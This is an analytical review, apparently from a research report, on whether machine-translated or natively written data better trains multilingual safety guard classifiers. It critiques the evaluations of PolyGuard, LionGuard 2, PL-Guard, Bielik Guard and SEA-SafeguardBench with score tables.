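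The 0.94 depends heavily on having the same annotators label both versions. In a simple statistical model where some texts are more likely than others to strike readers as harmful, the majority labels of two separate three-person panels reading identical English texts would agree at only about 0.6. This assumes that the panelists disagree with each other as much as these annotators did. A fairer check of translation would show the English to one panel and the translation to another, then compare their agreement with this kind of baseline.

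There are also reasons to doubt that the sample represents PolyGuard's training data:

- Part of the sample came from the test set, which GPT-4o translated in three steps by drafting, criticizing and revising. The training translations came from weaker models in a single step. In a separate check of TowerInstruct, which translated the training data into nine languages, GPT-4o rated 80% of its prompt translations as entirely correct but only 34% of its response translations. It rated 4% of the prompts and 6% of the responses as bad.
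- The researchers selected annotators for fluency, and did not require them to be native speakers. Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Thai together needed 75 annotator places, but only 10 of the 191 annotators described themselves as Asian. Second-language speakers, who are more likely to miss slang and connotations, therefore probably judged much of this text.

Finally, the check compared annotators' verdicts with each other, so it could not show whether the label PolyGuard copied was correct. MultiJail shows how an original label could be wrong. It was presented as a set of adversarial prompts, but when Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate the 315 prompts, the model rated 45 as benign or mostly harmless, including one that asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card.

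#### MrGuard's checks

Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini translate a sample of English prompts into Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Spanish. The same model then judged whether each translation was safe, and they discarded any example whose new label conflicted with the English one. This filter should catch cases like "warm a car". It could also discard good translations whose harm GPT-4o-mini fails to recognize in Arabic, leaving fewer difficult examples in the training set. CultureGuard used a different filter, based on translating the text back into English.

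Yang and colleagues also asked one native speaker each of Arabic, Chinese and Russian to rate 100 examples. The volunteers gave 0 if the safety label had changed, 1 if the label still fit but most of the meaning had changed, and 2 if both were preserved. They rated plain translations and two kinds of variants that GPT-4o-mini had written with local slang, places and institutions.

Because the scale combines label and meaning, an average score shows only the maximum number of labels that could have changed. The Chinese translations averaged 1.75, so they lost 25 of a possible 200 points. This could mean that 25 translations changed in meaning but kept their labels, or that as many as 12 changed labels. The table lists each average with the maximum share of labels that could have changed.

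| Text | Arabic | Chinese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain translation | 1.98 (at most 1%) | 1.75 (at most 12%) | 1.90 (at most 5%) |
| Local variant | 1.67 (at most 16%) | 1.73 (at most 13%) | 1.91 (at most 4%) |
| Local variant that is hard to translate | 1.32 (at most 34%) | 1.58 (at most 21%) | 1.75 (at most 12%) |

The ratings for plain translations are consistent with PolyGuard's check, in which roughly 3% of verdicts changed. They share one of that check's weaknesses, because the rating form showed volunteers the English prompt and its label. Each language also had only one rater, so we cannot tell whether the Chinese translations were worse than the Arabic ones or the Chinese volunteer was stricter.

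The hard-to-translate variants scored lowest in all three languages. GPT-4o-mini wrote them to sound more like local speech, a quality that plain translation tends to lack. Developers who make examples more natural in this way therefore have more reason to relabel them.

### Why removing poor translations did not clearly help

To test whether poor translations do much damage to a guard, Kumar and colleagues filtered PolyGuard's training data using a classifier they had trained to imitate GPT-4o's ratings of translation quality. They then retrained two versions of the guard, one based on Qwen2.5 and the other on Ministral. The Qwen2.5 version got worse on most benchmarks, while the Ministral version improved.

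The researchers suggest that poor translations helped the Qwen2.5 version because harmful text in the benchmarks is often badly written too, so training on clumsy sentences would prepare a guard for it. This is plausible for benchmarks that contain raw internet comments, but it does not explain why Ministral improved without the clumsy sentences, since both versions were trained on the same data and tested on the same benchmarks.

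The differences may have simpler explanations. The researchers ran each evaluation only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The filter was also imperfect. On held-out examples, it caught 73% of the translations that GPT-4o had rated as bad, and GPT-4o had given a better rating to 30% of the translations it flagged. Filtering also shrank the training set, but the researchers do not report by how much or compare the result with removing the same number of examples at random.

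The experiment also tested translation quality, which is different from label accuracy. A badly phrased request for bomb-making instructions is still harmful, so its label is still correct. If translation changed only about 3% of labels, many of the examples the filter removed probably had correct labels. The mixed result is weak evidence that clumsy wording does little harm, and almost no evidence about the effect of wrong labels. To measure that effect, researchers would need to have speakers of each language relabel the translations, then retrain the guard on the corrected data.

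### How models come to rely on translationese

A guard trained on correctly labeled translations can still learn the wrong cues, because models can detect translationese, the traces that translation leaves in text. In *Towards Debiasing Translation Artifacts*, Dutta Chowdhury, Jalota and colleagues (2022) trained simple classifiers to distinguish original from translated sentences in English, German and Spanish proceedings of the European Parliament. The classifiers were right 64% to 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

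A guard could learn to use this signal if translated and original examples differed in how often they were harmful. Suppose half the translated Polish examples in a training set are harmful, but only a tenth of the original Polish chats are. The guard could reduce its training errors by treating translated-sounding Polish as a sign of harm. It would then be more likely to miss harmful messages that Polish users had written themselves.

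Translation can also change the clues a model uses to make decisions. Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020) showed this in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained a multilingual model on English examples or on machine translations of the same examples. They tested it on Spanish items that professionals translated from English, and on 2,490 new items that native speakers wrote in Spanish.

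| Training data | Accuracy on Spanish translated from English | Accuracy on items written in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Original English | 85.5% | 81.0% |
| Machine-translated Spanish | 87.5% | 81.3% |
| Machine-translated Finnish | 87.1% | 81.1% |

Training on translated Spanish raised accuracy by two points on the translated test but only 0.3 points on the test originally written in Spanish, which is about the normal variation between training runs. Training on translated Finnish helped almost as much on the translated test. The benefit therefore came mainly from training on translated text rather than from learning Spanish.

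Artetxe and colleagues traced the effect to words that the two sentences share. A model trained on English learns that sentences with many words in common often follow from each other. When translators work on the two sentences separately, they may choose different words for the same thing. This reduces the overlap, so the English-trained model relies on it too much. A model trained on translations learns to rely on it less. The effect was smaller and less consistent in question answering. The researchers think this is partly because the translators of those tests could see the question and the relevant passage together.

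The same thing could happen when a guard judges a chatbot's response. A response that repeats the key terms of a harmful prompt is more likely to comply with it, so a guard might learn to rely on repetition. PolyGuard's translation models translated text in separate chunks, so the same English term could be translated differently in the prompt and the response. Translating the two together would reduce this risk. However, Artetxe and colleagues did not test guards, and their results do not show how large the effect would be in safety data.

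The effects of translation on a model can be partly removed. Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues trained a natural language inference model on English sentences that had been translated into German and back, then tested it on original English. It scored 63.5% accuracy, against 65.6% for a model trained on the originals. When they removed the features that distinguished translated from original sentences, accuracy rose to 64.9%, recovering two thirds of the loss.

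Evidence from LLM judges is closer to the way benchmarks use guards. In *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to choose between a human-written text and a machine-translated version. They used 200 pairs in each of 30 languages, showed every pair in both orders and counted only consistent choices. GPT-4o showed little preference for the machine-translated version in languages with plenty of training text, but a much stronger one in low-resource languages. Judges tended to prefer text whose representations inside the model were more English-like and text that was easier to predict from an English translation.

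A grader with a similar bias could treat native and translated replies differently even when they are equally harmful. But choosing the better of two answers is a different task from deciding whether one answer is harmful, so the study does not show whether translationese would change a guard's verdict or, if it did, whether the verdict would be more lenient or more severe.

### What happens when the English source lacks local content

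*Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) measured how much missing local content matters in translated knowledge tests. It compared machine translations of MMLU, a widely used English multiple-choice test, with seven question sets written in Danish, Estonian, Lithuanian, Norwegian or Swedish. The researchers ran 29 models on each set and checked whether scores on the translated test helped predict scores on the native one, after accounting for model size and language proficiency.

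How useful translated MMLU was for predicting results on Swedish tests depended on how much their content overlapped. It was most useful for university entrance and professional licensing exams, which cover many of the same subjects, and added nothing statistically significant for questions about Swedish people and events. Those questions were also the only ones that required free-form answers, so the format may explain part of the difference.

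Missing local content may be less of a problem for guards than for knowledge tests. No amount of translated American exam material will teach a model the name of a Swedish politician. But a guard trained on English examples of fraud may recognize an M-Pesa scam without having been trained on one, because the deception is similar. It is less likely to recognize an insult that depends on a local taboo, unless its base model learned about that taboo in pretraining.

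## Which training data generalizes better when the two are compared directly?

Adding machine-translated examples to English ones greatly improves a guard's performance in other languages. It is much less clear whether natively collected examples would improve it more. In the few direct comparisons, guards tend to do best on tests that resemble their training data. Each comparison also changed something besides the source of the text, such as dataset size, harm policy or labeling, which could also explain the results.

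### What translation adds to English training

Comparing WildGuard with PolyGuard helps measure the effect of translation, because WildGuard was trained on the English dataset WildGuardMix and PolyGuard was trained mostly on translations of it. Qwen tested both on prompts from RTP-LX, the toxicity test in 40 languages. The table gives F1 scores for these two guards and two others, including NemoGuard, which was also trained for English.

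| Guard | English | Chinese | Spanish | Japanese | Indonesian | Arabic | Average of 40 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 93.9 | 80.6 | 80.3 | 53.1 | 41.5 | 17.3 | 43.9 |
| NemoGuard | 95.4 | 77.4 | 78.1 | 53.4 | 34.9 | 21.1 | 42.7 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 91.2 | 89.1 | 89.0 | 90.2 | 74.6 | 84.9 | 80.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.0 | 47.4 | 48.3 | 49.2 | 50.7 | 46.6 | 46.6 |

WildGuard's F1 falls from 93.9 in English to 17.3 in Arabic. If nearly all its Arabic flags were correct, that score means it caught only about one in ten harmful prompts. PolyGuard scores slightly lower than WildGuard in English but 68 points higher in Arabic. In Chinese and Spanish, where English training already worked fairly well, PolyGuard leads by only about nine points.

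Some of PolyGuard's lead may come from its base model. PolyGuard is fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and WildGuard from a version of Mistral-7B, which has weaker support for many languages. PolyGuard leads WildGuard by 33 points in Indonesian, which is not among PolyGuard's 17 training languages, and this suggests that the base model matters. Either the safety training carried over from other languages or Qwen2.5 was already better at Indonesian.

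But the base model probably does not explain the whole gap. NemoGuard, built on a Llama model, has almost the same weakness as WildGuard. Kumar and colleagues also trained a version of PolyGuard from Qwen2.5-0.5B, which is about one fourteenth the size of WildGuard's base model, and it still reached 71.6 on RTP-LX's non-English prompts. Fine-tuning the same Qwen model on only the English part of WildGuardMix would be a cleaner test, but the PolyGuard paper does not report one.

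#### How RTP-LX was made

In principle, *RTP-LX* (de Wynter, Watts and colleagues, 2024) tests more than translation. It started with about 1,000 openings of toxic sentences from Reddit, some openly toxic and others seemingly mild but leading to a toxic ending. One professional translator per language adapted them, replacing American references with local equivalents where possible. In Haitian French, for example, George Washington became Toussaint Louverture.

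Native speakers also wrote 50 to 100 new prompts for each language other than English. These prompts had to be free of profanity, hard to translate into English and tied to the local culture. For a few languages, including Hebrew and Korean, the researchers added material from existing datasets. Three professional annotators per language, none of whom had worked on the translations, then rated each item's toxicity from 1 to 5.

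In most languages, locally written prompts make up less than a tenth of RTP-LX, so the score mainly reflects performance on adapted American text. A guard could miss every locally written prompt and still score well overall.

Most RTP-LX prompts are also harmful, so false alarms lower F1 relatively little. If 80% of the prompts were harmful, a rule that flagged everything would have an F1 of 88.9, above PolyGuard's average of 80.9. de Wynter and colleagues saw the same problem with accuracy. The first Llama Guard matched the human labels more often than the other language models they tested, but came second to last when they corrected for chance agreement.

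PolyGuard's high scores could therefore hide a tendency to flag too much, and there is some evidence for this. XSTest is an English test of harmless questions that sound dangerous, paired with harmful ones. When Qwen scored guards on chatbot replies to XSTest prompts, PolyGuard got an F1 of 63.4 and WildGuard got 94.7. PolyGuard also trailed by 29 points on a Chinese translation of the test. False alarms are a likely cause of the gap because the test is designed to provoke them, though F1 alone cannot confirm this.

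#### Why Llama Guard 3 scores low in every language

Llama Guard 3 scores only 50.0 in English, so its low average of 46.6 does not seem to come mainly from a failure to understand other languages. It scores slightly higher in Indonesian than in English, even though Indonesian is not on its list of supported languages.

A difference in harm policy is a better explanation. Kumar and colleagues count an RTP-LX prompt as unsafe if its toxicity rating is above 1, the lowest possible rating. Llama Guard 3's policy covers crimes, hate speech, sexual content and other specific hazards, but has no category for ordinary insults or profanity. Llama Guard 3 scored 99.0 and 99.5 in Qwen's evaluation on HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, two English tests made up of plainly dangerous requests.

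A guard's average on a multilingual test is therefore a poor measure of the effect of its training languages. The drop from English to another language is more informative because the harm policy stays roughly constant. From English to Arabic, WildGuard loses 77 points, PolyGuard 6 and Llama Guard 3 only 3. However, Llama Guard 3 has less room to fall because its English score is already low.

### Translations against chat logs in PolyGuard

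Kumar and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of translated and natively collected data for guards. They trained three guards from each of three base models, one on only the translated WildGuardMix data, one on only the real chat logs and one on both. They scored the nine guards on three groups of tests.

| Base model | Training data | PolyGuardPrompts | Multilingual test suite (F1) | Patronus sets (recall) |
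|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Translated | 84.95 | 74.56 | 79.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Chat logs | 64.69 | 74.63 | 82.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Both | 83.79 | 74.88 | 81.27 |
| Ministral-8B | Translated | 84.32 | 73.86 | 77.07 |
| Ministral-8B | Chat logs | 63.11 | 75.35 | 85.76 |
| Ministral-8B | Both | 83.44 | 73.87 | 77.29 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Translated | 82.22 | 69.99 | 74.84 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Chat logs | 59.40 | 65.08 | 72.21 |
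| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Both | 80.06 | 70.35 | 78.82 |

The mixture of the two kinds of data never comes last in the nine comparisons, but it comes first in only three. The researchers' conclusion that it is more robust than either kind alone is therefore true in a limited sense. Chat logs alone gave the highest recall on the Patronus sets for the two larger models, and also the highest F1 on the multilingual suite for Ministral.

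The mixture is also only slightly better than translations alone. On the multilingual suite, adding chat logs raised F1 by 0.32, 0.01 and 0.36 points. With only one run per evaluation, gains this small could easily be due to chance. On the Patronus sets, the two Qwen models gained more, at 1.5 and 4.0 points, but Ministral gained only 0.2.

The chat logs look better when the size of each training set is considered. The chat-log set had less than a third as many examples as the translated set, yet the larger models trained on it did about as well or better outside PolyGuardPrompts. The smallest model scored five points lower on the multilingual suite and nearly three points lower on the Patronus sets when trained on chat logs instead of translations. A small model may need more examples because it starts with weaker ability in each language.

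#### What the three scores measure

The difference is large only on PolyGuardPrompts, where classifiers trained on chat logs score about 20 points lower than those trained on translated data. PolyGuardPrompts is a translation of the WildGuardMix test set, so it closely resembles the translated training data.

The score also measures much more than harm detection. The paper calls it an average F1, but for all three guards trained on both kinds of data, it equals the mean of seven scores reported elsewhere in the paper. Only two of the seven measure whether the guard correctly identified a harmful prompt or response, while one measures refusal detection and four measure whether the guard named the right harm categories. The guards trained on chat logs could have lost much of the 20 points by naming the wrong category for text they correctly flagged.

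The multilingual suite is less multilingual than its name suggests. Its average gives equal weight to 12 results from four datasets, and six of the 12 are for English. Almost all the text behind the other six is translated:

- OpenAI's moderation test set, put through Google Translate
- XSafety, also machine-translated, then corrected by professionals
- MultiJail, translated by people
- RTP-LX, adapted by professional translators, plus the short handwritten part

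XSafety and MultiJail account for eight of the 12 results because GPT-4o labeled each dataset twice, once with Llama Guard 3's instructions and once with those of another guard, Aegis. GPT-4o also did all the labeling of the chat logs, so a guard trained on them could score well by reproducing GPT-4o's labels, including any mistaken ones.

The Patronus sets come from Patronus AI's test of Llama Guard 3. They include text that people wrote in other languages, such as Thai tweets, but five of the eight datasets are English. The main version of PolyGuard, trained on both kinds of data, averaged 91% recall (the share of harmful items caught) on the English datasets, compared with 84% in Portuguese, 65% in Ukrainian and 46% in Thai. Recall was lower in Thai than in Ukrainian even though only Thai is one of PolyGuard's training languages, so translated examples did not guarantee good results on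 tweets. The datasets also use different definitions of toxicity, which could explain part of the gap.

Adding chat logs helped most on ToxicChat, an English dataset of real users' prompts to a chatbot. The benefit there cannot come from more natural wording in other languages. More likely, the guard learned what people ask chatbots, whatever language they use. ToxicChat is one of eight equally weighted datasets, so a gain of about 12 points on it would explain the larger Qwen model's entire improvement on the Patronus average.

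Ministral's recall on the Patronus sets was 85.8% after training on chat logs alone and 77.3% with the translations added. The translations may have made it worse at recognizing harm, or more cautious about flagging prompts. WildGuardMix's harmless but dangerous-looking prompts should reduce a guard's false alarms, which recall does not measure.

#### What else differed between the training sets

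Even with better tests, the experiment could not isolate the effect of translation, because the two training sets differ in many other ways.

| | Translated set | Chat-log set |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1.47 million | 0.43 million |
| Who first wrote most prompts | LLMs | Chatbot users |
| Most common harms | Non-violent crimes and hate | Sex crimes and sexual content |
| Source of labels | Several LLMs and existing labels, copied from English | GPT-4o, judging each text itself |
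| Languages | Equal amounts of all 17 | Amounts unreported; much could be English |

If the guards trained on chat logs were better at detecting sexual content in Italian, the reason could be the real Italian, the greater amount of sexual content in the logs, or the labels that GPT-4o assigned directly to the Italian text. The results give some support for including real conversations in a training set, but little evidence about whether Italian conversations are better than translated English ones.

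### An earlier comparison in Ukrainian

*Toxicity Classification in Ukrainian* (Dementieva, Khylenko and colleagues, 2024), which predates PolyGuard, compared translated and native data using the same base model throughout. Its classifier detected toxic language, not dangerous requests to chatbots, but the experiment improved on PolyGuard's by testing every training set on its own kind of data and on both other kinds.

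The researchers built three Ukrainian datasets. For the first, they machine-translated English comments from Jigsaw, a toxicity dataset. For the second, they searched Ukrainian tweets for words on a list of obscenities and labeled the matches toxic. The harmless examples were tweets without those words, plus sentences from news and fiction. For the third, they paid crowd workers who had passed a Ukrainian language test to label tweets. They then fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, on each dataset. The table shows the F1 scores for these models and for a method that translated each test item into English and used an existing English classifier.

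| Method | Training examples | Translated test | Keyword test | Crowdsourced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on translated comments | 24,616 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Train on keyword-filtered tweets | 12,606 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| Train on crowdsourced tweets | 3,000 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Translate the input into English | None in Ukrainian | Not tested | 0.58 | 0.65 |

On the human-labeled tweets, a classifier trained on 3,000 crowdsourced examples had an F1 of 0.99, while one trained on eight times as many translated examples had 0.67. A developer who wanted to moderate Ukrainian tweets would clearly have done better to pay for labels. But the comparison heavily favored the crowdsourced classifier, because the same workers had labeled its training tweets and the test tweets under the same instructions.

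Dementieva and colleagues conclude that the model trained on translations was the most resilient on unfamiliar data. The scores only partly support this. Its lowest score on such data was 0.67, slightly above the crowdsourced model's 0.62. However, the crowdsourced model had the higher average, 0.78 against 0.72. That average overstates how well the crowdsourced model generalizes, because the crowdsourced and keyword datasets both drew on the same collection of tweets. In the only comparison between clearly different sources, neither model transferred well. The crowdsourced model scored 0.62 on translated comments, and the translated model scored 0.67 on crowdsourced tweets.

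The researchers suggest that some comments lost their toxicity in translation but kept their toxic labels. This would lower the crowdsourced model's score on the translated test even when it classified comments correctly. To avoid this problem, the team had native speakers check samples from two translation systems and chose the one that better preserved toxic words, but about 10% of its translations were still poor. The definitions of toxicity also differed, as the Ukrainian datasets focused on obscene language, while the Jigsaw labels also covered threats and insults that may contain no obscenity.

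How developers select and label text can matter more than whether it is native. Ukrainian speakers wrote all the keyword-labeled tweets, yet the classifier trained on them did worst on both unfamiliar tests. It scored 0.99 on its own test mainly because that test's labels also came from a keyword list.

### Adding translations to local data

Most developers can use both kinds of data. Experiments in Poland and Singapore had different results on whether adding translations helps when a team already has some local examples.

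#### Polish

For PL-Guard, Krasnodębska and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 6,487 Polish examples written by LLMs and labeled by people. A second version of the training set added 8,029 translated items from WildGuardMix, and a third added 135,497 items from PolyGuard's Polish data. HerBERT is a small Polish language model, and PLLuM is a version of Llama adapted to Polish. The table shows macro F1 on PL-Guard's test set, followed by the score on a copy full of typing errors and other character-level noise.

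| Base model | Polish examples only | Plus translated WildGuardMix | Plus PolyGuard's Polish data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.889 / 0.782 | 0.886 / 0.789 | 0.938 / 0.814 |
| PLLuM 8B | 0.815 / 0.721 | 0.891 / 0.794 | 0.929 / 0.748 |
| HerBERT | 0.927 / 0.913 | 0.931 / 0.901 | 0.935 / 0.879 |

All three models did best on the clean test with the largest training set. Adding different data could easily have lowered their scores, because the test came from the same process as the original Polish examples. HerBERT gained less than one point, while PLLuM gained 11, possibly because PLLuM had no earlier safety training and 6,487 examples were too few for a model of its size.

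On noisy text, HerBERT's score fell steadily from 0.913 to 0.879 as the researchers added data. PLLuM improved with the first addition, then lost more than half of that gain with the second. Tests on clean text can therefore miss a drop in performance that users who type quickly or disguise words would notice.

No version was trained only on translations, but PolyGuard comes close to that. Its main version, which was not trained on PL-Guard's examples, scored 0.924 on the clean test. HerBERT, at roughly a sixtieth of its size, scored 0.927 after training only on the 6,487 Polish examples. The local examples were clearly efficient, but PolyGuard nearly matched that score without anyone labeling new Polish data. LLMs wrote the text in the Polish dataset, so neither result shows what Polish users' own prompts would have added.

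Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Bielik Guard*, collected 6,885 texts from Polish users, a mixture of prompts to Polish LLMs and social media posts. They recruited more than 1,500 volunteers to rate the texts, and each text received seven or eight ratings on average. They trained the guard to predict the share of volunteers who saw a given harm in the text, so that borderline cases would not count as certain.

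The small version of Bielik Guard is the same size as the HerBERT guard that Krasnodębska and colleagues trained on local and translated data. On real user prompts, the small Bielik Guard had a precision of 77.65% and raised false alarms on 0.63% of safe prompts, compared with 31.55% and 4.70% for the HerBERT guard.

If both guards were tested on the same prompts and labels, we can also use these percentages to estimate how many harmful prompts each one caught. For every 1,000 safe prompts in the test, Bielik Guard would have caught about 22 harmful prompts and raised about 6 false alarms. The HerBERT guard would have caught about the same number of harmful prompts but raised 47 false alarms, which is a large practical difference for a company with mostly harmless traffic.

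Wróbel and colleagues suggest that the translated data may not reflect how Polish users write. That may be part of the explanation, but there are others:

- Bielik Guard's training data included user prompts, the same kind of text as the test. The HerBERT guard would have had this disadvantage even if all its synthetic examples had originally been in Polish.
- Bielik Guard has five harm categories and the HerBERT guard has 14. If the test labels followed the shorter list, a correct flag for election misinformation, for example, would count as a false alarm.
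- The researchers had adjusted the threshold for crime after an earlier version flagged too much. That change alone raised Bielik Guard's precision from 67.27% to 77.65%, but on a separate set of mostly crime-related prompts, it cut recall from 70% to 56%.

#### Singapore

Adding translated data hurt performance in *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025), which describes a classifier built for the Singapore government. The team gathered comments from local forums, many of them in Singlish, which mixes English with Chinese, Malay and Tamil. To improve coverage of Malay and Tamil, they had GPT-4o-mini translate comments into both languages, but F1 fell, so they removed the translations. After reading some of them, they suspected that GPT-4o-mini had softened the toxic language or misunderstood the context.

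The comments were already about life in Singapore, so missing local content cannot explain the failure. The classifier's design may help explain it. An OpenAI model first converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and LionGuard 2 trains only a small network that classifies these embeddings. Translated examples therefore could not improve the system's underlying knowledge of Tamil, as they might when a developer fine-tunes a whole language model. They could only change how the small network classified embeddings, and mislabeled translations would train it to classify some texts incorrectly.

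LionGuard 2's final training set had no machine-translated Chinese, Malay or Tamil. In tests of Singapore-specific content, it scored 88.1 in Singlish but only 66.6 in Tamil, where the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 scored 73.0. Removing bad translations improved the results but did not make up for the lack of good Tamil data.

The same project also compared local and foreign training data. The classifier's average F1 was 80.3% when trained only on Singaporean comments, 45.3% when trained only on public English datasets, and 81.5% when trained on both. The 35-point gap is the largest in any of these comparisons, but Tan and colleagues had not translated either set. Local slang and topics probably account for part of the gap. The local comments also came from the same kinds of forums as some of the tests, and the public datasets had been made for other harm policies. Some fit so badly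 that including them lowered F1 by as much as 30%.

### Translating the input instead

A developer can also leave the training data in English and translate each message into English before classifying it. This requires no labeled examples in the user's language, and improving either the translation system or the English classifier helps without new safety training in every language.

Researchers at Meta and two universities tested this approach in *Translate, then Detect* (2025), using ten toxicity datasets in 17 languages, all written and labeled by people. For each language, they compared the best combination of translation system and English classifier with the best classifier that read the original text. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives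 an AUC of 0.5.

Translation outperformed the direct classifier in 13 of 16 languages when the direct classifier was trained on a different kind of text from the test. For example, translation raised AUC from 0.64 to 0.85 in Ukrainian and from 0.67 to 0.82 in German. When the direct classifier was trained on the same dataset that supplied the test, translation did better in only three of seven languages. It was clearly worse in Russian, with an AUC of 0.90 against the direct classifier's 0.97.

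Translation's 13 wins include Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, where both methods scored below 0.5, worse than guessing. Both also scored below 0.5 in Hindi, which comes from the same dataset as those four, and in Hebrew, which comes from another. The consistent failure on the first dataset could mean that its labels were reversed during testing, in which case the direct classifiers would have won the four languages credited to translation. Without these six languages, translation still won in nine of ten, losing only in Arabic.

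The researchers also gave translation more chances to win by picking the best result from many combinations of translators and classifiers. When they used a single classifier for both methods and chose only the translator, translation still won in 12 of 16 languages, so the choice of classifier does not explain most of its success.

The Amharic result, one of the three wins against a specially trained classifier, needs rechecking. The best combination reached 0.99 with Llama 3.1 8B, a small general-purpose model, as its translator. This doesn't fit the study's finding that translation generally helped more in languages with more text and better translation systems, because Amharic had by far the least web text of the 17 languages.

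Whether to translate the input therefore depends on which classifiers already exist and how well translation systems handle the language. A company with a good classifier trained on the kind of messages its users send will often do better using it than translating. If the only alternative is a classifier trained on other kinds of messages, translating into English is a strong first choice for a language like German or Portuguese. The benefit is less certain for low-resource languages, where developers most need an alternative to collecting data.

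The study included no classifiers trained on translations, so it does not compare translating the training data with translating the input. The Ukrainian experiment does. Training on translated comments gave an F1 of 0.77 on the keyword test and 0.67 on the crowdsourced test, while translating the input gave 0.58 and 0.65. But the English classifier used on the translated input was a different, smaller model, so the two approaches differed in more than what was translated.

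Translating the input can also remove the harm before classification. In *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025), a system translated the Spanish insult "hijo de puta" ("son of a whore") as "jerk." A strict English classifier might still flag "jerk," but one that allows mild insults would not.

*Translate, then Detect* also measured how often Llama 3.1 8B refused to translate a text, before and after fine-tuning on translation examples. Refusals fell in every language, and annotators found that the fine-tuned model translated every text in a sample that the original model had refused. Toxicity detection improved in only 11 of the 17 languages, mostly those with plenty of available text. In some of the others, the fine-tuned model's translations were less useful to the classifier than the original model's.

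Asking an LLM to judge the original text directly avoids translation. In the same study, Llama 3.1 8B did this poorly in low-resource languages. Translating the text first and using a conventional English classifier was more accurate in six of the seven. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, so current models may well do better.

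## How do existing guards do on locally written or locally grounded tests?

Existing guards are good at telling harmful prompts from safe ones when native speakers write about local subjects and the harm is obvious. They do much worse on requests that are harmful only because they break a local taboo. They also do poorly on those requests in English, so translated training data is unlikely to be the main cause of the poor results.

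The tests differ in how local they are. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) started from questions by African professionals, but LLMs wrote the conversations that the guards judge. Native speakers wrote the prompts in Aya Red-teaming, a collection from the AI company Cohere. The table compares these two tests with three from earlier sections. SEA-SafeguardBench has two rows because its two cultural subsets have different origins.

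| Test | Languages | Who wrote the text | Who labeled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-SafeguardBench, in-the-wild prompts | 7 Southeast Asian languages and English | Native speakers | The writers |
| SEA-SafeguardBench, taboo prompts | The same | An LLM, from English templates; people translated the results | Four annotators per item |
| AfriGuard | 10 African languages and English | Grok 3, in English; native speakers corrected machine translations | Three native speakers per item |
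| PL-Guard | Polish | LLMs, in Polish | Llama Guard, then Polish annotators |
| UbuntuGuard | 10 African languages and English | LLMs, in English; Google Translate did the rest | Nobody separately; LLMs had instructions to follow or break a policy |
| Aya Red-teaming | 8, including English | Native speakers | The writers |

Native speakers wrote the text in only two of the six rows.

### Prompts by Southeast Asian writers

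For the in-the-wild prompts, Tasawong and colleagues asked native speakers from seven countries to choose local topics, such as a festival, a law or a superstition. For each topic, they wrote a safe and a harmful prompt in both English and their own language. The local languages are Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese, with 420 to 480 prompts in each. One harmful prompt from Thailand is a request for a post insisting that a sky lantern festival does not disturb flights.

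*SEA-Guard* reports these AUPRC scores on the in-the-wild and taboo prompts. ShieldGemma is a Google guard designed mainly for English. The last row gives the score for ranking prompts at random, which equals the percentage of harmful prompts.

| Guard | In-the-wild, English | In-the-wild, local languages | Taboo, English | Taboo, local languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 98.6 | 94.9 | 53.8 | 41.0 |
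| Llama Guard 3 8B | 97.4 | 95.6 | 55.4 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 98.7 | 98.0 | 54.2 | 47.6 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 98.0 | 96.0 | 58.7 | 59.4 |
| Random ranking | 50 | 50 | 22 | 22 |

Gaps of two or three points mean little here, because the same team reports different scores for Qwen3Guard on the same in-the-wild prompts in local languages. Its score is 98.0 in this paper but 95.3 in the paper that introduced the benchmark.

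All four guards score almost as well in local languages as in English on the in-the-wild prompts. PolyGuard was trained on only one of the seven local languages, Thai, so most of its ability here must have carried over from other languages or come from its base model.

The benchmark's third subset consists of corrected translations from English safety datasets. On average, the models that Tasawong and colleagues tested scored 5.7 points lower in local languages than in English on those translations, and 6.1 points lower on the in-the-wild prompts. The similar drops are weak evidence that guards have not come to depend on translationese, because such dependence should have made the drop clearly larger on text by native speakers. The evidence is weak because the same people wrote both versions of each in-the-wild prompt, so some local versions may be translations of the English. Scores close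 to 100 also leave little room for differences.

At their default thresholds, the guards missed many of the harmful in-the-wild prompts. The benchmark's F1 scores and false-alarm rates imply that, in local languages, PolyGuard-Qwen caught about 74% of them, Llama Guard 3 about 54%, and the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma 33%. All three flagged fewer than 4% of the safe prompts. Tasawong and colleagues found that F1 for Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma peaked at a threshold of around 0.1, well below the usual 0.5.

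### Requests that break local taboos

For the taboo prompts, Tasawong and colleagues listed things that people should not do in each country, such as touching a Buddhist monk without permission. An LLM then filled in English templates that asked for content encouraging the act, presenting it as acceptable, or explaining how to do it. Professional translators put these prompts into local languages. The guards therefore did worst on translated prompts and best on prompts by native speakers, the opposite of what critics of translated training data would predict.

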